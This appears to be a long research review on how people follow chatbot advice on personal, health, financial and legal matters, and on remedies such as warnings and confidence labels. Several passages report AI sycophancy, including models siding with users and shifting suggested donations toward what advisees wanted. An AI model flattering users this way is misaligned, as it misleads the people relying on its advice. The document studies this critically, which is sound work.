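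In the control group, which had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5 percent also reported following the chatbot's advice. Discussing a personal problem therefore added about 16 percentage points. Much of the remainder may reflect suggestions that were easy to follow, or people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers could not check what anyone had actually done.

People were not much more careful when more was at stake. Among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62 percent reported following the advice, and the share stayed above 60 percent for advice that was consequential or hard to reverse. People were slightly more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had information about them (77.7 percent) than when it did not (73.6 percent).

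Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being with standard questionnaires. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who did not. This was just as true of advice about hobbies, so the reason may only be that people who are ready to make changes tend to feel better. The advice was also safer than it might be at home, because the researchers' software blocked potentially harmful replies to 22 participants.

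In a study by Maier and colleagues, some of the 572 participants made a real decision about how to split a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those who talked to a person did. Yet average donations were £25.80 after ChatGPT's advice, £28.30 after a person's and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest reduction in giving.

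ChatGPT's advice didn't change how much people donated, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because an adviser that agrees with people should leave their decisions where they were. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It had moved towards the people it was advising. An adviser that does this changes few decisions, including bad ones. Human advisers didn't change donations either, so in this case people lost nothing by asking a chatbot.

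The trials also differ in whether people were likely to start with a preference, which may explain their results. People who had to divide £97 already had one, and their first choice strongly predicted their last. Someone who asks how to sleep better or prepare for an interview may have no plan, and so be easier to influence.

The quality of an adviser's reasons seems to have a limited effect on whether people follow the advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Participants found human advisers more trustworthy, but the same advice persuaded them equally whether the researchers attributed it to an LLM or to a human philosopher. In another experiment, an LLM that had just given inappropriate, rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. In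 the last experiment, the LLM gave good reasons for its recommendation, absurd reasons, or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons seemed to make people less likely to adopt the advice.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each answer by whether it seems good enough. That protects them from nonsense, but an ordinary chatbot seldom writes any. If Dana's chatbot told her that she deserved some space from her sister, the advice would sound sensible whether or not it was good.

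### Weeks of advice

Most of these studies involved a single conversation, but Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups held 12 conversations about personal matters with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group had no chatbot. By the end, people with the agreeing chatbot were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven), though they spent as much time with others.

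The researchers think satisfaction changed because people compared others with the chatbot. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by other people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. Among those who used the agreeing chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. The change in satisfaction was small, at a fifth of a point, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over a year.

Chatbots increasingly remember their users, which could strengthen such effects. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this in *Tailored to you* with 992 people who sought relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, one had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one had no information about the person. By the end, people in all three groups felt closer to the model and rated it more useful, more competent and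 better to take advice from. Personalisation made little difference to these changes and mattered less than repeated use.

At first, personalisation made people less receptive to advice. The version with memory had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise must have caused the difference, perhaps by making the chatbot seem presumptuous. Luettgau and colleagues, by contrast, found a small gain.

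People who used the version with memory or the one without personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot had the questionnaire did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for friends. That explanation is a guess, and the study had no group without a chatbot to show how people's answers would have changed anyway.

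### Whether newer models agree less

The evidence on newer models conflicts. Anthropic used examples of how users push for agreement to train Claude Opus 4.7, and the model was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on relationship advice. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a further small improvement in Anthropic's audits, from 1.77 for Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a 1-to-10 scale where lower is better. Anthropic gave no margin of error for those scores.

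*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the broadest comparison, found no clear progress. It covers models available up to September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, and used an LLM to count the supporting and opposing considerations in each model's first reply. Every model offered more support than opposition, and since 2024 the imbalance has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance. Many plans are sensible, so more support than opposition is not always a fault, but the imbalance would have clearly shrunk if models had learned to challenge people more.

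These findings are compatible if companies have reduced gushing praise and giving in to pressure, but their models still tend to side with the user. Anthropic's test may also overstate the new model's improvement. It used conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, and any model would tend to look better than its predecessors on cases where they had failed.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the same models in their consumer apps and through the interface that software developers use. Sycophancy differs between the two, so a score from the developer interface may not describe the chatbot on someone's phone. The study also includes a test that doesn't need people to judge who is right. It gives a model both sides of the same conflict, each written as the user's own story, and counts how often the model clears both.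 A chatbot that would tell both Dana and her sister that they had done nothing wrong is probably just agreeing with whoever is typing.

### What people gain by asking

Chatbots can give good advice. Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and had people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, coaches and counsellors, rate replies without knowing who had written them. The raters ranked replies by GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the readers' favourite human replies, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But they were judging the advice's likely effects, and nobody tested whether it worked.

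GPT-4o also beat the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 was slightly better. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6 percent of people who had tried an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot wanted to continue with the agreeing one. They chose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that makes its chatbot more candid therefore risks losing users to a competitor with a less candid chatbot.

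Feeling understood has some value in itself, especially for someone who has nobody to talk to late at night. Kumar and colleagues cite users of the companion chatbot Replika who valued having support on demand and without judgment. A chatbot also lets people raise something embarrassing without anyone they know finding out, although the company that runs it may keep a record.

Anthropic also found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional. Only 22 percent of people seeking guidance mentioned having turned to another source, such as family, friends or a professional, though others may have done so without mentioning it. An agreeable chatbot is riskier for people who ask no one else. If Dana also talks to a friend who knows her sister, she may hear the other side of the story; otherwise, the chatbot's agreement may be the only opinion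 she gets.

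## What people do with the advice and what harm follows

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health don't follow up with a professional. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March. In the past year, 32 percent had used AI for health information or advice, 29 percent for physical health and 16 percent for mental health. Among those who asked about physical health, 42 percent did not later follow up with a doctor or other provider. Among those who asked about mental health, 58 percent did not.

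### The visits people skip

KFF's news release *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) describes the 42 percent as people who "did not follow up", which doesn't mean they never see a doctor. Someone who asked AI to explain a diagnosis had already seen one, and someone who asked how to eat more fibre had nothing to follow up. The figure also doesn't show that the chatbot's answer was the reason people didn't follow up. Not following up is more worrying among young adults, because 21 percent of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, about twice the share among older people.

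Speed was the main attraction of AI, and 65 percent of users in the KFF poll called it a major reason for using AI. Nineteen percent gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18 percent gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32 percent cited cost. A second KFF poll, in May 2026, found that 29 percent of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier (KFF, 2026). The poll's summary suggests that few users of AI or social media check what they read, but the figures on checking cover only social media.

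A poll by West Health, a group of nonprofit organisations, and the polling company Gallup asked more directly whether AI had kept people away from care. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), the poll surveyed 5,660 adults from Gallup's randomly recruited panel between October and December 2025. A quarter of them, equivalent to more than 66 million Americans, had used AI for health information. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, an Associated Press report by Swenson and Sanders (2026), specifies that they had done so in the past 30 days.

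In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked whether, in the past 30 days, people had not seen a provider they otherwise would have seen because of what AI told them. Fourteen percent of recent users said yes, which Raynes and Maese project to about 14 million adults in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.

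That projection of 14 million does not match the headline share of users. Fourteen percent of 66 million is about 9 million, and 14 million would require about 100 million recent users, or 38 percent of adults. Gallup asked the question of 2,407 of its 5,660 respondents (43 percent, before weighting), so it evidently counted more people as recent users here than in its headline. The larger group may include people who read AI summaries while searching, but neither Gallup's article nor West Health's release explains the difference. A safer estimate is that 9 to 14 million people skipped a visit.

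Skipping a visit can be the right choice, as when a chatbot correctly tells someone to treat a cold at home and saves them the price of an appointment. In the same poll, 19 percent of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 22 percent said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. But 11 percent said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Users could report only the unsafe advice they recognised, and neither poll reports what happened to the people who skipped a visit.

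In the Gallup poll, 33 percent of recent users trusted the information, 34 percent distrusted it and 33 percent did neither. Only 4 percent trusted it strongly. In the KFF poll, 69 percent of those who had asked about physical health trusted AI at least "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Much of the gap probably exists because Gallup offered a neutral answer, which a third of users chose.

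### Decisions about money

Surveys about money mostly ask whether people consult AI, and few ask what they did next. One exception is *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults by the polling company Verasight. Nine percent had used what AI told them to decide how to save, budget or spend. Five percent, or about 50 people, had put money into a particular investment because of what AI told them, and 4 percent had picked a financial company that way. The results don't show whether the investments did well.

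Consumer research for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in Britain, found that 16 percent of people who manage their own finances use AI for at least one task, and that most of them check its output against other sources. Marchant (2026), in *FCA: One third of consumers using AI for pension advice*, reports a figure of 29 percent, but this is a share of the 5 percent of respondents who had looked for pension advice in the past year, or about 1.5 percent of everyone surveyed.

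A separate FCA survey covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or would consider buying them. According to FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 38 percent thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output, while 86 percent understood the need to check the sources it gives. These shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of the sample held both views.

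In the same survey, 32 percent wrongly expected an official compensation scheme or ombudsman to pay them back if AI advice went wrong. A client of a regulated adviser can have a bad recommendation put right, but someone who follows a general chatbot has no such protection, so the same mistake can cost them more.

### Going to court without a lawyer

Court records are better evidence of action than polls, because a person who files a complaint has already acted. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11 percent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. There were 41,490 such cases that year, compared with an average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Cases in which both sides had lawyers did not decline,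 so there is little sign that people were dropping their lawyers in large numbers.

The timing alone does not show that AI caused the rise, and Shah and Levy make no causal claim, but they offer two further pieces of evidence. The growth is concentrated in cases where the main difficulty is writing the complaint, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases. They also ran a detector on 1,600 sampled complaints. It flagged text as AI-written in 1 percent of those from 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026, with one false alarm among 800 complaints that predate these tools.

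In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a critic named Tashea objects that rising debt and defaults also push people into court without lawyers. Filings without lawyers rose nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, when AI could not have been the reason. Financial hardship probably explains part of the recent rise too, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because the number of cases in 2025 was 79 percent above the earlier average.

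Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked at how such cases ended. Since nobody records whether a plaintiff used a chatbot, he scored each complaint on three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He compared complaints that scored above and below a threshold. The table covers complaints filed after ChatGPT's release that people wrote without a court's standard form.

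| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff not seen before in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where a judgment named a winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional but failed more often. The difference in wins isn't meaningful, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner and plaintiffs won about three of them. The difference in dismissals is better supported, but it doesn't show that AI makes a given case weaker. Newcomers may use chatbots to bring claims that no lawyer would take and that they would not have pursued before. The outcomes also cover only finished cases, and some flagged complaints must come from people who write that way without AI.

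Invented citations are a more direct harm. According to Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, the vast majority of the rulings on fake AI citations that websites have tracked involve people without lawyers. The article adds that there is too little data to tell how widely AI is used in Canadian courts. Without that figure, nobody can calculate what share of AI-assisted filings contain an invented case.

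### Three errors on record

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the treating doctors, describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. The bromide poisoned him, and its level in his blood reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He hallucinated, tried to escape and spent three weeks in hospital. Two weeks after he went home, he was stable without medication.

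Nobody knows exactly what he asked or what the chatbot replied, because the doctors had no record of the conversation. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors think probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. That answer might have passed a test of factual accuracy. In response to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to its service terms.

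*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is much better documented. After their grandmother died in November 2022, a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. A screenshot shows the chatbot's answer that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy excluded claims after travel. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal did not establish whether the chatbot was an LLM, because the airline gave no information about how it worked. The conversation took place in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older program with scripted answers.

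PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* relays a Guardian report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a British tax-free savings account with a yearly limit of £20,000. ChatGPT also wrongly said that travel insurance was compulsory for most trips to the EU. It is not known how many people received either answer or whether anyone acted on it. A saver who followed the ISA advice would break a tax rule, while a traveller who followed the insurance advice would buy a policy that many people would want anyway.

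Cases like these show how harm can happen, but not how often. The bromide poisoning case reached the medical literature because the illness was rare and the man's doctors asked about his diet. If someone waited a day too long to get an infection treated because of a chatbot's advice, the hospital would probably record only the infection.

### A worked estimate for one kind of question

Surveys and tests supply more inputs to the expected-loss formula for the question of whether to see a doctor than for any other. In the KFF poll, 16 percent of US adults, or about 42 million people, had used AI in the past year to help decide this, close to the 15 percent in Pew's health survey. The table covers only one kind of error, in which the person needs urgent care and the chatbot recommends something less urgent.

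| Factor | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a year | 42 million | 126 million | People measured; one or three questions each is a guess |
| Problem needs urgent care | 0.5% | 3% | Guess |
| Chatbot recommends too little urgency | 5.5% | 17% | Measured, on invented cases |
| Person accepts the advice | 20% | 80% | Guess |
| Person waits long enough to come to harm | 10% | 50% | Guess |
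| Average cost of the harm | $2,000 | $20,000 | Guess |
| **People harmed a year** | **about 230** | **about 257,000** | |
| **Expected loss a year** | **about $0.5 million** | **about $5.1 billion** | |

The low error rate comes from the psychiatric test of 15 models. The high one covers all six emergencies on which the Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health, while the team's figure of 52 percent covers only two of them.

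The high estimate of the loss is about 11,000 times the low one. The measured error rate accounts for a factor of three, and the guesses account for the remaining factor of 3,600. A more accurate test of chatbots would therefore barely narrow the range. Better data on how many of the people who ask have something urgent, and what they do after reading the reply, would help much more. The high and low estimates are both unlikely, because each requires every factor to be at its extreme.

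The Gallup poll allows a rough check on the range in the table, because people who skipped a visit had both accepted the advice and acted on it. If 14 million people skip a visit each month and one in 100,000 of them is harmed as a result, that is 140 people a month, or about 1,700 a year. If one in 1,000 is harmed, the total is 168,000 a year. Both totals fall within the table's range, but the share harmed is again a guess.

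The acceptance rate in experiments is a poor estimate of how often people act on wrong chatbot advice in everyday life. People followed 80 percent of the planted wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but such studies have trivial stakes and an unusual number of errors. Puzzles also give people no evidence that an answer is wrong, whereas someone with a worsening asthma attack gets continual evidence against the chatbot's advice. People may ignore a good deal of wrong medical advice, since many of the chatbots' correct suggestions in the Oxford trial never reached people's final answers.

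Other differences between the experiments and everyday use point the opposite way. The experimenters planted errors at random, or in questions they had picked, so anyone could receive one. In everyday use, errors are more likely when someone leaves out an important symptom, and a person who doesn't know that a symptom matters is also less likely to notice that the reply overlooks it. People who are more likely to get a wrong answer are then also more likely to accept it, so multiplying the average chances of each underestimates how often people accept wrong answers. People who can't afford a doctor may also be more willing to believe that they don't need one.

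### What people would have done otherwise

Whether asking a chatbot helps depends on what people would have done otherwise. Suppose 1,000 people with an urgent problem ask a chatbot that misses 17 percent of such cases. If they all follow its advice, 830 go for care. If a telephone nurse would have sent 950 of them, asking the chatbot keeps 120 people at home who should have gone. If they would have decided alone and only 600 would have gone, asking the chatbot leads 230 more people to seek care.

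In the KFF poll, 19 percent of users gave cost as a major reason for using AI and 18 percent gave access. Some probably gave both, so the share who gave at least one is between 19 and 37 percent. In the Gallup poll, according to West Health, 32 percent of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. A chatbot may well be the best source of advice these people have, but correct advice to see a doctor does little for someone who still can't pay for one.

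For many others the alternative is a web search. Karandeep Singh, who oversees AI at the University of California San Diego's health system, told Swenson and Sanders that he sees AI as a better way into web search because it summarises what people used to dig out of many links. The Oxford trial gives this opinion little support, since its chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing care. If the same holds for current chatbots, most of the harm in the table would also have happened after an ordinary search.

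*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the FCA's board, reports that only 9 percent of British consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Someone who moves £10,000 from an account paying 1 percent to one paying 4 percent gains £300 a year, a benefit that surveys of chatbot errors would not record. A chatbot that occasionally gets a limit wrong could still leave many savers better off than they would be with no advice.

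A lawsuit also burdens other people. The filing fee in a US federal court is $405, so a plaintiff with a 2 percent chance of recovering $25,000 has an expected recovery of $500 and might reasonably sue if the work takes little time. The judge and the defendant have to deal with the case however weak it is. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or similar step that takes someone's time. The formula omits this burden because it includes only the user's own loss.

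It also omits benefits that are hard to price. Cohen-Sasson points out that having a court consider a complaint can matter even to a person who loses. He also notes that more people win if more people file and the share who win stays the same.

### One error given to many people

Friends, neighbours and forum posts are often wrong too, but in different ways and at different times, whereas a widely used chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If 1,000 people with the same refusal letter as Dana each asked a different friend, and each friend had an independent 10 percent chance of giving too late a date, about 100 people would be misled, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 asked one chatbot that had a 10 percent chance of having the rule wrong, there would be a 90 percent chance that nobody was misled and a 10 percent chance that everybody was.

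Suppose 1,000 people need to know the deadline for appealing a decision to stop their rent support. If each asks a different friend, and each friend independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected number of people misled is 100. The expected number is the same if they all ask a chatbot that has a 10% chance of giving everyone the same wrong answer, but the harm may differ. If a local advice charity can rescue 200 late appeals, it can help everyone whose friend was wrong. If the chatbot is wrong, 800 people still lose their rent support. That makes an average of 80 losses with the chatbot, compared with none with friends.

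Checking an answer with other people also helps less when they all used the same chatbot. If three friends each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong only once in 1,000 times. If they all got the same answer from a chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time, they will all be wrong once in ten times, and someone who asks them will take their agreement as confirmation. Using a second chatbot may not help much either. Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models, and a saver who compared it with ChatGPT on the ISA limit would have found that they agreed on the wrong figure of £25,000.

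In finance, Mills warns that reliance on similar models and data could lead to herding and common points of failure. If a chatbot recommends the same fund to a million people, their purchases can move the fund's price, an effect no individual adviser's mistake would have.

A chatbot's answers vary, so real cases fall between these extremes. In the SUV experiment, whether people got the wrong cargo figure depended partly on how they worded the question. Two people with Dana's letter might get different dates from the same model on the same day.

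When a chatbot gives many people the same wrong answer, somebody can find the error and fix it for everyone, whereas nobody can correct 100 separate friends who each give bad advice. If a benefits office received hundreds of late appeals that all gave 30 April as the deadline, it could trace the mistake and publish a correction, and the chatbot company could change the answer. But the office would see the pattern only after those people had missed the real deadline of 31 March.

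## What makes people rely on wrong answers less

A remedy has to work before the person acts on the answer, because a correction published in May doesn't help someone whose deadline passed on 31 March. A remedy can also make people reject right answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, and a warning makes people reject a tenth of its answers. Out of 1,000 answers they would otherwise have accepted, they now reject 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right one does good, or if people check the answers they doubt. A better remedy would make people reject a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Paying people and giving them immediate feedback did this in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but people rarely get either when they ask everyday questions.

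### Warnings that chatbots make mistakes

The simplest remedy is a notice that the chatbot can be wrong. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three invented patients, the students chose between two diagnoses that both fitted the case. They then read an explanation, presented as ChatGPT's, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

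Students changed their diagnosis 15.3 percent of the time without the notice and 15.9 percent with it. They gave ChatGPT's opinion about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research, so there was little reliance for the notice to reduce. The result is also too imprecise to rule out that the notice halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because neither diagnosis was clearly wrong, the trial can't show whether a notice protects people from errors. The students also had medical training and an opinion of their own, and Dana had neither when she asked about her deadline.

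In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) used advice that was clearly right or wrong. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars, in which they had to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the chatbot might not know their full situation.

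The researchers divided how often people followed good advice by how often they followed bad advice. Someone who follows 60 percent of the good advice and 40 percent of the bad has a ratio of 1.5. If a warning lowers those figures to 45 and 30 percent, the ratio is still 1.5, so the person has become more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The reminder raised the ratio on the logic questions. On the jar questions, it made people give the advice less weight but did not improve the ratio.

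Even on the logic questions, scores after the advice did not differ detectably between people with and without the reminder. Across all groups, people got 36.0 percent right alone and 46.1 percent with advice. They would have reached 62.1 percent if they had chosen the right answer whenever either their own answer or the advice was right. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a fixed reminder that they see every day.

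Blanchard and colleagues reviewed this research and conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies for companies to use but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they describe, a message discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims that AI had written. Dana could agree that chatbots make mistakes and still see no reason to doubt the date of 30 April.

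### Fewer medical disclaimers

When answering health questions, chatbots have largely stopped saying that they are not medical professionals or not qualified to give medical advice. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each of 500 common health questions three times. They counted only such statements as disclaimers, not advice to see a doctor.

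The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also varied widely by company. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2 percent of its replies in 2024, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none in 2025.

For medical images, the paper reports that the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 19.6 to 1.05 percent, but the second figure doesn't match its detailed results. The four 2025 models it lists average about 10 percent, mainly because Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 68.8 percent of its replies about chest X-rays.

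The researchers tested the models through the interface for software developers, so they did not count notices that a consumer app displays. They finished testing in April 2025, and companies have since replaced these models.

O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use. He objects that this leaves users to judge the advice, even though his research found that they trust it too much.

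The trials of warnings suggest that the drop in disclaimers did less harm than its size implies. The old disclaimers were also poorly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7 percent of its replies about mental health, but to only 13.7 percent about emergencies and 0.3 percent about the safety of medicines. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers to depend on how serious the question is, which could at least draw attention to the replies most worth checking.

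### Teaching people what to ask

People can also learn in advance which questions are risky. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested two short lessons on 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Six members of the public helped design the lessons. One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes 40 seconds, another looked at seven images with the same content, and a control group saw an infographic about healthy eating.

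Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT health questions. The lower-risk questions were about general knowledge, such as what gout is, and the higher-risk ones were requests for personal advice, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

| Average score | Animation | Images | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
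| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT's limits (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lessons made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT the risky questions. They remained as willing to ask it the others, even though their trust in it fell.

However, participants stated their intentions a few minutes after a lesson that had taught them which answers were sensible, and people often fail to do what they intend. Someone with a worrying test result may still ask a chatbot. The survey also kept people on the page until the animation had finished, which a social media feed would not do. Nobody in the trial had to judge a chatbot's answer, so the trial doesn't show that the lessons help people recognise a wrong one.

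The lessons also make people miss right answers if they stop asking a whole kind of question. One of the higher-risk questions was whether symptoms call for a doctor. In the Oxford trial, people using their normal sources chose the right care no more often than chatbot users did, so avoiding the chatbot might make little difference. But teaching people not to ask could harm those whose only alternative is to guess.

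### Marking the doubtful parts

A chatbot could help people focus their doubts on the weak parts of an answer by saying where it is unsure. *Is That Clear?* cites an earlier experiment in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people rely less on a model's answers. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the effect in that experiment depended heavily on the phrasing.

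Bo and colleagues also tested colouring the words the model was least certain about. On the logic questions, this made people reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to follow less good advice, and the ratio did not clearly improve. On the jar task, people became less willing to adopt good advice in full.

The colours show how probable each word was as a continuation of the text, not how likely the claim is to be true. In Dana's reply, an unusual verb might turn red while "60 days" stayed unmarked, because that phrase is common in texts about appeals.

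*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often overall, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were reliable. When the marks instead showed which relations stated in the answer were uncertain, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the marks rather than checking the answer themselves.

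Warren and colleagues tested simpler labels on 5,151 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure medicine. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most carried a label, such as "high confidence", "30%" or source icons. One wrong answer gave five times the correct starting dose of the medicine.

People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. The gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was about as small. They also rated medical answers slightly less accurate than others, whatever the confidence signal. This is some evidence that people are more careful with serious subjects, which Blanchard and colleagues had found no study testing. But people gave lower ratings to right medical answers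 as well as wrong ones.

The researchers chose the labels, so a low-confidence label was just as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. The experiment shows that people respond weakly to such labels, but not how much accurate labels would help. Accurate labels may be hard to produce, because the models in the psychiatric triage test rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they missed.

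People also interpret confidence labels differently. In interviews with eight young users, some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched the source. One would check less after seeing a high-confidence label, thinking the chatbot had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

People lost more trust after learning that an answer was wrong if the answer had been labeled high-confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that labels should lean toward low confidence. But more right answers would then be labeled low-confidence, so people would reject or recheck more of them.

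### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Links let people check the answer, whereas an explanation gives them more of the chatbot's own text. Kim and colleagues compared the two using factual questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The first two columns of figures in the table come from their experiment. The last two, calculated from the first two, show how often people would end up with the right answer if the chatbot were right 50 or 90 percent of the time.

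| What the reply contained | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People right, chatbot 50% accurate | People right, chatbot 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Showing sources without an explanation protected people best against wrong answers, but showing both is better overall if the chatbot is right more than about 57 percent of the time. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, leaving out the explanation stops people from accepting about nine wrong answers but makes them reject about 59 right ones. That is worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it may be for a dose of medicine. The calculation assumes that people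 would behave the same with a more accurate chatbot, although they would probably accept more of its answers, both right and wrong.

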